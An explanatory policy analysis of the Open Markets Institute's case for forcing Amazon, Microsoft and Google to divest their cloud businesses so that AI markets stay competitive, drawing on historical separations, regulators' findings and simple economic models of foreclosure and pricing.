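# The Open Markets Institute's case for breaking up Big Tech to keep AI markets competitive

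## What does the Open Markets Institute want to break up, and where does the idea come from?

The Open Markets Institute is an anti-monopoly think tank in Washington, led by the writer Barry Lynn. Since 2023 it has argued that Amazon, Microsoft and Google should have to give up their cloud businesses, which rent out computing power and storage over the internet. AI developers need that computing power, and the three companies that rent it to them also build or finance AI. The institute wants to end this combination through structural separation, a rule that bars a firm controlling an essential service from owning businesses that compete with the service's customers. The usual method is divestiture, the forced sale or spin-off of a business.

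AI products depend on several layers of technology, known in the industry as the AI stack: chips, cloud computing, foundation models (large general models, such as Google's Gemini, on which developers build many products) and the applications people use. The AI Now Institute's *The AI Supply Chain* records remarks by Alvaro Bedoya, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), at a November 2023 event that the Open Markets Institute co-hosted. Bedoya said that big technology companies owned or controlled most of what it takes to dominate the field, from semiconductors up to the user interface.

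The institute focuses mostly on the cloud layer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, often called the hyperscalers, control two-thirds of global cloud capacity, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* (2025). Max von Thun, the institute's Europe director, says in *Testimony before the European Parliament's Internal Market Committee* that they hold around 70% in Europe, and that European providers hold only 15%, half their share in 2017. Google is a distant third. These figures cover all cloud computing, including hosting websites and storing company records, so they are only a rough guide to who controls the computing power that trains AI models.

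### Khan's article and its precedents

The idea of separating such businesses is much older than the AI boom. The modern case for it comes from a law review article by Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025. Khan had worked under Lynn, first as a policy analyst when Open Markets was a programme of the think tank New America, and later as the institute's legal policy director. She was a fellow at Columbia Law School by the time the article appeared, and she thanks Lynn on its first page.

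Khan (2019), in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, starts from a conflict of interest. Amazon runs a marketplace and also sells its own goods there. Apple runs the App Store and competes with the music service Spotify, which complained in 2016 that Apple had blocked a new version of its app. A company in this position can discriminate against the businesses that depend on it. It can also copy them, because it sees their trade in detail. Amazon, for example, knows which products shoppers clicked on without buying, and which price change finally persuaded them to buy. Requiring the platform to serve everyone on equal terms deals with discrimination but does little about copying. Khan proposes removing the motive for both by barring the platform from competing with the businesses that depend on it.

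Khan goes through earlier cases in which American lawmakers did this. In 1906 Congress passed the Hepburn Act, whose "commodities clause" barred railroads from carrying goods they had produced themselves. The clause was aimed at coal, because railroads owned mines and independent mine owners had to ship over their rivals' tracks. The Senate passed the act by 71 to 3, after several senators had secured an exemption for timber. Over the following years, the Supreme Court decided that a railroad could carry coal from its own mine if it sold the coal before loading it, and that it could own shares in a coal company. But the Court held in 1911 that a railroad could not run that company as "a mere department of the railroad". Four years later it ruled against a railroad that had spun off its coal business but still shared directors and an office building with it and dictated its contracts. By the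 1920s the test was common control, and owning shares alone did not break the law.

Banking followed in 1956, when the Bank Holding Company Act gave companies that owned two or more banks two years to sell their non-banking businesses. The act exempted companies that owned only one bank. By 1970 the six largest American banks had all reorganised to qualify for this exemption, and Congress ended it.

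In 1970, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred the three national television networks from syndicating their own programmes and from taking a financial interest in those of independent producers. Khan counts this separation as a success: between 1970 and 1990, the number of independent stations rose from 65 to 340, and the networks' share of the prime-time audience fell from 90% to about 62%. But cable, satellite and the video recorder arrived in the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the change the separation caused. The FCC itself pointed to these technologies when it dropped the rules in 1995.

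The telecoms cases come closest to cloud computing. In the 1960s a new industry of data-processing firms depended on telephone lines, and the telephone companies wanted to enter it. The FCC allowed them in only through a fully separate subsidiary, which could not use the parent's name or its spare network capacity. The line between carrying data and processing them soon blurred, because some services did both. The FCC redrew it in the late 1970s and limited the separation to AT&T and GTE, the two largest carriers. In 1986 it switched to equal-access rules, having decided that separation deprived the public of too much efficiency and innovation. Meanwhile the Justice Department had sued AT&T for monopolising telephone service and equipment, and in the settlement AT&T gave up its local telephone companies. Those companies then had to offer every long-distance carrier access "equal in type,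 quality, and price" to what AT&T got. One judge, Harold Greene, supervised the arrangement for twelve years.

Khan finds six purposes behind these laws. The most obvious is removing the conflict of interest. Lawmakers also wanted to stop a protected monopoly from using its profits to expand into another market, to keep essential systems resilient, to widen the range of producers and programmes, and to keep private power dispersed. The sixth is administrability, her term for how easily an agency can enforce a rule. The institute has relied on it ever since.

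The argument is that an ownership rule is easier to enforce than a rule requiring equal treatment, because the regulator only has to know who owns what. To enforce equal treatment, a regulator has to notice a slightly worse price, a late installation or a slow repair, and then prove that it was deliberate. The FCC admitted that such favouritism came in many forms and was hard to detect, and that "even the injured party may not be aware" of it. Khan concedes that ownership rules are crude and forbid some harmless combinations along with the harmful ones, but she thinks their clarity justifies this.

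The history Khan recounts makes the advantage look smaller than this. The courts needed over a decade to settle when a railroad "owned" a coal company, Congress took fourteen years to deal with the one-bank loophole, and the FCC's first boundary between communications and computing proved unworkable. An ownership rule spares the regulator a lot of daily policing, but someone still has to define what the rule covers, and the firms concerned have every reason to exploit any ambiguity. Most of the separations also came with a duty of equal access, as Khan stresses, and that duty still had to be policed. The record therefore supports adding ownership rules to conduct rules much more strongly than it supports replacing conduct rules with them.

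Khan also says further study is needed on how to define a platform and where to draw the line between the platform and the commerce on it. Her case studies are Amazon's marketplace and its Alexa voice assistant, Google's search engine, Facebook, and Apple's App Store. The institute extended her argument to renting out computing power, which none of her case studies covers.

### The proposal from 2023 to 2026

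In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, the Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* called for five immediate actions. One is to recognise cloud computing as essential infrastructure, separate its "ownership and control from the largest gatekeeper platforms", and regulate it as a public utility. Another is to reverse the mergers, investments and partnerships through which those platforms try to control AI development, and to block similar deals in future.

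The next version has more detail and more caution. Max von Thun and Daniel Hanley (2024), in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, which the institute published that October with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, describe three possible cuts:

- **Cloud from AI services.** An owner of both can favour its own AI, or a partner's, over that of the rivals who rent from it.
- **Foundation models from operating systems.** An owner of both can give its model exclusive features or better access on phones and computers, and so lock users in.
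- **Chips from cloud.** An owner of both can tune its hardware to suit its own cloud and AI, and leave competitors with something worse.

*Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* proposes break-ups tentatively. Big Tech firms "could be forced" to divest their clouds, a split between models and operating systems "could conceivably" follow, and chips are an "area for potential intervention". Von Thun and Hanley offer these break-ups mainly as remedies for antitrust cases, where they judge a sale simpler and more robust than a behavioural remedy, which tells a firm how to act but leaves its ownership intact. The Open Markets Institute's summary of the paper more bluntly calls for breaking up concentrations of power "across the AI technology stack", along with non-discrimination rules, which oblige a dominant firm to serve all customers on equal terms.

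In 2025 the institute narrowed its proposal to the cloud and made it unconditional. *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, by von Thun and Claire Lavin, makes three recommendations. First, the three dominant companies would have to divest their cloud businesses, which independent owners would run. Second, a dedicated regulator would audit and stress-test the clouds, require them to work with one another and let customers take their data elsewhere, and make sure that anyone could rent on fair and equal terms. Third, governments would move some of their own cloud spending away from the three companies and pay for "public compute" for researchers, non-profits and start-ups, though the state would not replace private industry as the main supplier. The plan follows the old American pattern of separation plus equal access, and adds public money. However, in *The Corner Newsletter* of 17 November 2026,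 the institute dismissed government equity stakes in AI companies as "fundamentally unworkable".

The report also gives a reason for divestiture that the conflict of interest Khan describes does not cover. Besides favouring its own services on its cloud, a company can use products outside the cloud, such as an operating system, to lock customers into the cloud. In that case, the company is using its commercial business to strengthen its platform.

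By February 2026 the demand had softened again. For Europe, *Taming the Hyperscalers*, by von Thun and Colville, recommends "moving towards the full ownership (or functional) separation" of the cloud from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This comes last in a list that begins with enforcing existing EU law, above all the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which puts advance duties on the large platforms it designates as "gatekeepers". Accepting functional separation as an alternative is a significant concession. It lets a company keep its cloud and run it through a separate affiliate, much as the FCC let telephone companies into data processing. The same shareholders still profit when the company's AI beats a customer's, so the company still has a motive to discriminate and the regulator still has to monitor its conduct. If Khan's argument from incentives is right, functional separation is a different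 and weaker remedy than full ownership separation.

The institute wants all three companies covered. When the European Commission preliminarily decided in June 2026 to designate AWS and Azure as gatekeepers, the Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* welcomed the decision and asked for an investigation of Google Cloud as well. Google's cloud is smaller, but the institute argued that it strengthens the company in AI, search, video and advertising.

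Since then the institute has spent much of its effort on technology closer to the user. In November 2026 it published *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a report on AI agents, which are assistants that act on a person's behalf. George Colville (2026), a researcher at the institute, warns in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* of a single assistant through which people shop, read the news and deal with government. Whoever owned it could charge merchants for access and steer what users see. Colville doubts that unhappy users will be able to switch, as they would in a competitive market, because Google, Microsoft and Meta can attach their assistants to products people already use. The accompanying chart covers 29 Google products, including Android, Chrome and Gmail, and 18 from Microsoft, including Windows, Edge and Word.

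Selling the cloud businesses would leave nearly all of those products with their current owners. Of the breakups proposed in 2024, only the split between models and operating systems bears on agents, and it would not affect Gmail or Word. Rules of conduct may suit this problem better, and some of the institute's own work takes that approach. In June 2026 Sally Hubbard, in *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, asked policymakers to ensure either that agents work for their users or that users know when an agent is working for a corporation. The institute's outline of its AI programme, *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest*, promises to "restructure the tech stack" and discusses non-discrimination and interoperability, but does not mention selling the clouds. In the autumn of 2026, however, the institute's *Right of Way* still called for breaking up Waymo, Google's robotaxi sister company,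 and Google Maps.

### What each cut would do to the three companies

Von Thun and Hanley describe their cuts in general terms. Applied to what the three companies own, they come out roughly like this:

| Cut | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud from AI services | Google Cloud leaves; Gemini stays with Search | Azure leaves; Copilot and the in-house models stay | AWS leaves; Alexa stays, and the Nova models need a new sales channel |
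| Models from operating systems | Gemini and Android end up under different owners | Windows and the in-house models end up under different owners | Small effect, mostly on Fire tablets and televisions |
| Chips from cloud | The TPU chips leave Google Cloud | The Maia chips leave Azure | The Trainium chips leave AWS |

Google has the most to lose because it is strong in all four areas. Amazon would lose its most profitable business if cloud were separated, but separating operating systems would barely affect it. Microsoft is an awkward case because Copilot has relied heavily on models from OpenAI, a company Microsoft has invested in but does not control, and a rule about ownership might not cover that arrangement.

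Taken literally, the three cuts would require Google to split into only two companies, not four. They forbid pairing chips with cloud, cloud with AI services, or models with operating systems, so one company could keep Google Cloud and Android while another kept Gemini and the chips. The 2025 report rules out that split, because it objects to an owner of operating systems using them to sell its cloud. Google would then have to become at least three companies, and chip design could go with either Android or Gemini.

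Separating the chip businesses is the hardest of the three proposals to reconcile with the institute's own account of the market. Von Thun and Hanley estimated in 2024 that Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC each held roughly 80 to 95% of their part of the advanced chip business, Nvidia in design and TSMC in production. They also observed that most attempts to reduce this dependence came from big technology companies developing their own chips, which they thought did little for anyone else. That understates the benefit to others, since Google and Amazon rent their chips to outside developers, including Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. An independent company selling Google's TPU chips could supply every cloud provider, which would help competition, but it would have to survive without the guaranteed customer that paid for the chips' development. The 2024 report proposes the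 separation without weighing that benefit against that risk.

### Could an independent cloud build its own models?

If AWS became an independent company, it would still have its data centres, engineers and many AI customers, and it could still train its own foundation model. If it trained one, the conflict of interest would return.

The AT&T settlement was meant to keep monopoly and competitive businesses apart even after the sale, so it restricted which markets the separated companies could enter. Judge Greene went further and barred AT&T itself from electronic publishing for seven years, because he feared it would favour its own publications on its network. The institute seems to want something similar. Von Thun and Hanley write that structural intervention should also "prohibit the re-amalgamation of such power", and the 2025 recommendation makes little sense if the new cloud companies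 can acquire AI services again. But neither the principle nor the recommendation specifies how long a ban would last, or whether it would cover buying AI companies, building models, or both.

A permanent ban would keep three potential competitors with more computing power than almost anyone else out of the market for models, but without one, the breakup might have to be repeated in ten years.

Separation is a remedy for favouritism, so it also wouldn't remove advantages that don't depend on favouritism. Google trains Gemini in its own data centres. If it sold Google Cloud but kept enough of those data centres for its own use, it would no longer have the conflict of interest that comes from renting to rivals, but it would still have far more computing power than a start-up could afford.

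### Would minority stakes in AI labs be banned?

The three companies have invested in AI labs as well as building their own AI products. According to the 2024 report, Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and Google and Amazon together had put $6 billion into Anthropic. A cloud company with a large stake in one lab has some reason to treat that lab's rivals badly, though less than if it owned the lab outright. With a 20% stake, for example, it gains 20 cents from each extra dollar the lab earns, but bears the whole loss if a rival lab moves its business to another cloud.

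In 2023 the institute asked regulators to reverse the platforms' investments and partnerships, which sounds like a ban. A year later, Von Thun and Hanley were more selective. They would nullify exclusive partnerships "that unfairly limit competition" and otherwise rely on merger control, which depends on how much influence an investor has gained. In the EU the test is "decisive influence", which usually means at least half the votes. In Britain it is "material influence", which the competition authority associates with 25% or more, though it once investigated Amazon's purchase of 16% of the delivery company Deliveroo. Von Thun and Hanley suggest that the EU bring its test closer to the looser British one. They also want authorities to count other signs of control, such as large transfers of data, mass hiring of a lab's staff, and terms that push a lab to use a particular cloud. Authorities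 could then use laws against anticompetitive agreements to address deals that merger law doesn't cover.

This is a reasonable way to treat partnerships, but it requires the case-by-case inquiry that an ownership rule is supposed to make unnecessary. The same thing happened with the railroads. Courts allowed them to hold shares in coal companies, checked whether they controlled those companies, and had to use general antitrust law against exclusive coal contracts that achieved what the commodities clause forbade. A cloud separation rule that didn't cover ownership stakes would probably have the same problem, with companies using long-term computing contracts as the railroads used coal contracts.

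A divestiture order would also have to specify which company gets Amazon's stake in Anthropic. If the retail company kept it, the stake would be harmless from the institute's point of view, because the retailer would no longer rent computing power to anyone. If the stake went with AWS, the newly independent cloud company would own part of one of its largest customers.

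## Do cloud owners tilt the AI market towards their own products?

A company that rents computing power to AI labs and also sells its own AI can favour itself in several ways. The most direct is to give its own teams priority when chips are scarce. It can also charge a rival lab more than it charges a partner, or bundle its own model into office software that customers already pay for, so that the rival has to compete with a product that seems free.

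A cloud owner also sees how much computing power a lab orders and when, which hints at what the lab is training. All three hyperscalers run online catalogues from which businesses rent models by many developers, so they can see which rival models sell and build their own to match. Egress fees make it expensive for customers to move their data to another cloud. A cloud company can also invest in a lab on the understanding that the lab will spend much of the money on the investor's cloud, which returns that money to the investor as revenue and gives the lab less reason to use another cloud.

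Cloud owners risk losing revenue if they favor their own AI products in most of these ways. AI labs are among the largest customers a cloud can have, and a lab that gets bad service may move to another provider.

### When does squeezing a rival pay?

Economists call this foreclosure, which means weakening a rival by denying it something it needs or making it more expensive. Suppose a rival lab buys $1 billion of computing power a year from a cloud owner, which earns a 30% margin on it. If the owner worsens the terms and the lab moves 40% of its purchases to another cloud, the owner loses $400 million in annual sales and $120 million in profit.

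Meanwhile, the lab's product becomes slower or more expensive, and some of its customers leave. The cloud owner gains only from those who switch to its own model, on which it earns a 60% margin.

| | Few customers switch to the owner | Many switch to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Sales the lab loses | $200m | $400m |
| Share that goes to the owner's model | 50% | 80% |
| Owner's extra profit on AI | $60m | $192m |
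| Owner's lost profit on cloud | $120m | $120m |
| Net result for the owner | −$60m | +$72m |

The owner breaks even if it captures $200 million of the lab's sales, since 60% of that is $120 million. The main economic argument for separation is that an independent cloud company would lose the same $120 million and gain nothing, so it would have no reason to squeeze the lab.

How much a cloud owner gains by putting a rival lab at a disadvantage depends heavily on where the lab's customers go. Google's Gemini is one of the strongest models, so a business that left Anthropic's Claude might well choose it. Amazon and Microsoft have no in-house model as strong, and much of the business they drove away from Claude would probably go to OpenAI or Google. So Google, which has the smallest of the three clouds, seems to have the strongest motive.

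Squeezing a lab costs a cloud owner less when capacity is scarce. The example assumes that the capacity the lab gives up goes unused. In a shortage, another customer takes it at once, so most of the $120 million loss disappears and the squeeze is profitable even in the left-hand column's case.

Owning part of the lab has the opposite effect. If the cloud owner held 15% of the lab, and the lab would have made a 50% margin on the $400 million of sales it lost, the owner's share of the lost profit would be $30 million. That would reduce its gain from $72 million to $42 million.

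### What have investigators found?

The most detailed evidence comes from the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). In January 2024 the commission ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over contracts and internal documents about their partnerships. Its technology staff based the report on what the five companies supplied up to September 2024 and on public information.

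The cloud companies learned a great deal about their partner labs. At least one saw its partner's customer numbers, and one followed weekly revenue trends. One document described a partnership as a "crystal ball" for future infrastructure needs. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output, and at least one regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive. This resembles the copying that Khan described at Amazon's marketplace, except that the labs had agreed to much of the sharing in return for money and computing capacity.

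FTC staff also found that cloud companies' investments in AI labs were linked to the labs' spending on their clouds. According to public reports, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion, while Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's. Internal documents from several companies linked the investments to the cloud contracts, and one listed the cloud commitment first among its reasons for the deal. At least one company had said publicly that the two were separate decisions. Some contracts also restricted a lab's dealings with other clouds, and at least one stopped the lab from releasing a new model on its own service before the model was available on the partner's cloud.

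The evidence is thinner on access to chips, which matters most to the institute's argument. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of capacity and couldn't sign long contracts. Another document included a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips. An ordinary commercial preference for big, long contracts would explain this without any plan to hurt rivals. Still, a cloud owner would lose least by denying chips to rivals when chips are this scarce. One company noted that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the infrastructure built for that partner or use it internally.

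FTC staff warned that a cloud company might limit computing power for labs other than its partner. They reported no case of this and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. But they took evidence only from the companies in the partnerships, not from the labs most likely to have been harmed, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none occurred.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reached formal findings after investigating for nearly two years. In its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), the clearest case of foreclosure involves Microsoft's ordinary business software. Companies can rent Windows Server and the database SQL Server through Azure, AWS or Google. For some products, AWS and Google pay Microsoft more than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. Most customers with existing licences can't take them to AWS or Google. The CMA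 estimated the two rivals' margins on the affected services and found them consistent with partial foreclosure, and it concluded that the licensing harms competition.

This is the same conduct as in the worked example, except that the input is software rather than computing power and the competitors are rival clouds rather than a rival lab. It is good evidence that one of the three companies, Microsoft, uses its control of an input against competitors, and it supports the institute's complaint that owners use products outside the cloud to lock customers into it. Selling Azure would remove Microsoft's motive. However, the conduct harmed Amazon and Google, and it is not evidence that cloud owners favour their own AI.

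The CMA also found that fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider in a year, partly because of fees for moving data out and technical differences between clouds. If customers rarely leave, a cloud owner can offer them worse terms without losing much business. A large lab can move more easily than a typical company, but still not quickly. FTC staff found signs that OpenAI was still moving its work to Azure 17 months after agreeing to do so in 2019.

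The CMA decided that two practices that worry critics, free cloud credits and discounts for customers who commit to a level of spending, were not harming competition. Credits could harm it if they grew, but the discounts were not a problem because rival clouds could profitably match them. The CMA also found that AI had not yet changed competition between clouds much. However, the institute is concerned with how clouds affect competition in AI, which the investigation did not set out to examine.

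Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic's computing power and also compete with it. In the October 2026 prospectus for its stock market flotation, Anthropic warned that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might "gain insight" into its business that helps them compete (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A prospectus lists possible risks, and Anthropic does not accuse the suppliers of having done either. But the warning is more than boilerplate, because the company has begun to spend heavily on reducing its dependence on them.

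Regulators have documented information flows, exclusive terms, circular spending, exit fees and Microsoft's licensing, but it is still a prediction that a cloud owner will withhold chips from a rival lab to help its own model.

### How independent are the leading labs?

The past few years give some reason to doubt the prediction. Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field with Google, and no cloud company owns either. Amazon and Microsoft have the two largest clouds but haven't produced a model as good. If owning the cloud decided who won in AI, both should have done better.

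The labs also buy from several suppliers. Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and between May and October 2026 it signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029. According to Forlini, Anthropic has built software that distributes its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which makes it harder for one supplier to dictate terms. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) also lists contracts with Nscale and Lambda, two smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips.

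OpenAI once had to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, under the terms in its *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, although they still reach Azure first in most circumstances. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

Defenders of the institute's case reply that these labs depend on the cloud companies for both money and capacity. The current deals bear this out:

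- **Microsoft and OpenAI.** Microsoft kept a 27% stake when it gave up exclusivity, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. In October 2025 OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, as Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* recounts.
- **Amazon and OpenAI.** In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, and OpenAI enlarged a $38 billion contract with AWS, according to index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*.
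- **Amazon, Google and Anthropic.** Anthropic (2026) closed its flotation in November at $83 a share. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%. Amazon also holds notes that would take it to 23.8% if it converted them all. At the offer price the two companies' holdings were worth over $300 billion, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*.

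Anthropic's spending commitments have grown even faster than the cloud owners' stakes. By the time of the FTC study, it had promised Amazon and Google about $7 billion. Kahn reports that its prospectus shows at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, of which at least $389.9 billion goes to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Even if SpaceX receives its full $120.5 billion, the other three get about $270 billion, more than half the total. Anthropic owes much of the money regardless of how much its customers use its models.

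Money on this scale makes the lab dependent, but it also gives it bargaining power, since no cloud company wants to lose a customer worth tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic is also arranging capacity of its own. Forlini reports that under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners will find the sites and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

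The stakes do not bring formal control. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares. A company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and an independent trust can appoint most of the board. A separation rule based only on voting control would therefore not cover a holding worth well over $100 billion.

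Amazon has now invested in both leading independent labs, so it has less reason to harm either of them. Labs without investment from any cloud company have the most to fear. They lack Anthropic's bargaining power and resemble the start-ups that couldn't get chips in 2023. The success of Anthropic and OpenAI is good evidence that a lab with a rich cloud partner can thrive, but much weaker evidence of what happens to a lab without one.

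### New suppliers and the Hugging Face deal

New suppliers of computing power weaken the hyperscalers' hold on the market, but some have the same conflict of interest. SpaceX, for example, supplies computing power and also makes the Grok models, which compete with Claude. The institute's plan would let it keep doing both.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what a cloud owner can do. A business that dislikes one cloud's terms can run the same model on another. Many developers find these models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, says more than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

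Nvidia could use Hugging Face to steer developers towards its own chips. Nvidia's chief, Huang, promises that developers will remain free to choose their hardware and cloud, and that the site will not require Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The department has also been investigating Nvidia's wider conduct for years (Hess, 2026, *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*).

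A promise like this leaves the motive in place, which is Khan's objection to conduct rules. But selling the clouds wouldn't remove Nvidia's motive either. The authorities have a simpler option here, which is to review the merger before it happens.

### Would separation make AI more expensive?

Splitting up cloud owners could raise prices, even if they do favour their own products. Critics of structural separation, including the International Center for Law and Economics, a research group sceptical of most antitrust intervention, stress the efficiencies of having one company own both stages of production. The best-known efficiency is that a single owner adds one markup, while two separate companies would each add their own.

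Suppose customers buy Q = 100 − P units of an AI service at price P, and supplying it costs nothing. An integrated monopolist's profit is P × (100 − P), which peaks at 2,500 when it charges 50 and sells 50 units.

Splitting the single monopolist in two creates a cloud monopolist, which charges a wholesale price w per unit, and a lab with a monopoly over the finished service. The lab earns (P − w) × (100 − P), so its best price is halfway between w and 100, and it sells (100 − w) / 2 units. The cloud company foresees this and earns w × (100 − w) / 2, which is highest when w is 50. The lab then charges 75 and sells only 25 units. The cloud company makes 1,250 and the lab 625, for a total of 1,875. Customers pay 50% more than they did under the single monopolist, and the two companies together earn less than it did, because each ignores the sales the other loses as a result of its markup.

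If many labs sell equally good services, competition pushes the final price down to the wholesale price of 50, the same price the integrated monopolist charged. Capping the wholesale price w at 10 would also help, since even a monopoly lab would then charge 55, and competing labs would charge 10.

The real AI market has several strong labs, so the jump from 50 to 75 exaggerates the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI already pay another company's markup on much of their computing power, so separation would add a markup only for in-house products such as Gemini. A lab that has committed to a fixed payment for capacity also pays little extra for each additional use, so the cloud company can profit without raising the price of every query.

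Common ownership also makes it easier to design chips and models together, but separate companies can get some of this benefit by contract. Anthropic works with AWS on Amazon's Trainium chips, and one participant in the partnerships that FTC staff studied estimated that such work had improved the chips' performance for their price. These contracts were unusually close, though, and backed by large investments.

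The cloud company's own markup is harder to fix. The CMA found that Microsoft and AWS have for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital, and a newly independent AWS would have the same market power. The institute wants a regulator to guarantee fair and equal terms, but equal terms alone would still let the cloud company charge every lab the same high price. The public-utility regulation it called for in 2023 could go further and cap the price. The regulator would then have to work out what computing power costs to supply, even as chips change every year or two, and set a price high enough that the owners keep building data centres.

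## Would a breakup make AI safer?

The Open Markets Institute also argues that concentration endangers the public. Whether a breakup would help depends on what safety means. Safety can mean that computing services keep running when something goes wrong, that the companies behind them answer to the public, or that AI systems don't cause severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control.

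The Open Markets Institute writes mostly about reliable services and accountable companies. Its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), which advises the White House on AI, warns that reliance on a handful of companies leaves "entire societies vulnerable to foreign attacks". It also objects to Amazon's power to cut off customers, as the company did with WikiLeaks and the social network Parler. The submission says little about harm from AI systems themselves, beyond remarking that concentration leaves consumers with fewer options, "including safe AI models".

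### Would the clouds fail less often?

In *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) argue that single points of failure are more likely when a few firms control critical infrastructure, which makes cyberattacks, disasters and faulty settings more dangerous. In *When It Comes to Understanding the Dangers Posed by Big Tech*, law professor Teachout (2025) warns that the collapse of just one of the three giants could close hospitals and ruin businesses.

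The Open Markets Institute cites the outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This is a weak example in support of a breakup, because selling Azure would have made no difference. None of the three cloud owners controls CrowdStrike, and its software failed on customers' own machines as well as in the cloud.

Three failures in 2025 are more relevant. In June, Google sent a policy update with blank fields to the system that checks customers' requests. The software couldn't handle the blanks, and because Google copies such updates around the world within seconds, it crashed almost everywhere at once. In October, two copies of an Amazon program that maintains internet addresses interfered with each other and erased the address of a database service in Northern Virginia. Many other Amazon services depended on it, and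 full recovery took about 15 hours. Nine days later, a bad configuration change in the network that directs Azure's web traffic disrupted Microsoft 365, Xbox and Alaska Airlines, among others, for about eight hours.

A new owner would have inherited the same software and data centres, and probably the same engineers. The institute's plan would separate AWS from Amazon but leave it as large as before, so customers would still depend on its data centres in Northern Virginia. Dividing AWS into several competing clouds might limit how far a failure spreads, but the institute doesn't propose that.

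Spreading customers over more clouds makes each outage smaller but doesn't make outages rarer. An individual customer gains much more from being able to switch. Suppose two clouds each fail for 10 hours a year, at unrelated times. A customer that can move instantly between them loses service only when both are down, on average about 40 seconds a year. In practice, switching is slow, and keeping a second copy of everything costs money. Rules that make clouds work together would reduce that cost, whoever owns them.

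In its own plan, the institute leaves resilience to its proposed regulator and justifies divestiture on other grounds. A similar plan by Asad Ramzanali, summarised in Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Analysis Outlines Solutions to Fix Lack of Competition*, also uses separate tools, with structural separation for conflicts of interest and designation as critical infrastructure for resilience.

Divestiture could still help indirectly. Microsoft's licensing terms make it more expensive to keep a backup on a rival cloud, and an independent Azure would have no control over those terms. Separate ownership would also protect a cloud business from financial trouble in its former parent's other businesses, much as American law separated banks from other businesses. That protection is relevant to the collapse Teachout fears, but software faults cause outages much more often than bankruptcy does.

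### Are smaller companies easier to control?

Teachout argues that the three companies have become too embedded to fail and know they can use this to dictate policy. Splitting them would reduce the wealth and range of interests behind each lobbying campaign. It might also set cloud companies against AI companies in Washington, since the AI companies would be their customers. However, an independent AWS would still be one of the world's largest companies, and governments still couldn't let it fail. It could also still cut off a customer like Parler. To address that problem, the institute proposes regulating the cloud as a public utility.

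A few large firms may also be easier to supervise than many small ones. Experts who can test advanced AI are scarce, and a regulator with 60 of them can put 20 in each of three companies but only two in each of thirty. Large companies also have compliance departments and a lot to lose from a fine. But a regulator that oversees only three companies may come to depend on them for information and staff. Banking supplies evidence for both views. American supervisors keep permanent teams inside the largest banks, yet in 2008 the government rescued several of those banks because it couldn't risk their collapse.

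This argument matters less for the institute's proposal than it seems to, because the breakup would turn three companies into about six, which is still few enough to supervise closely. The separated clouds could even help with supervision, because a lab needs a great deal of computing power to train an advanced model, and its cloud supplier can see how much it orders. Ramzanali's plan would require clouds to know who their customers are, but that requirement doesn't depend on separation either.

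### Do more competitors mean more shortcuts?

Competition can improve the kinds of safety that customers notice. A business can drop an assistant that leaks its files if it has an alternative. But when the harm falls on other people, customers have less reason to switch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure, and adds that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

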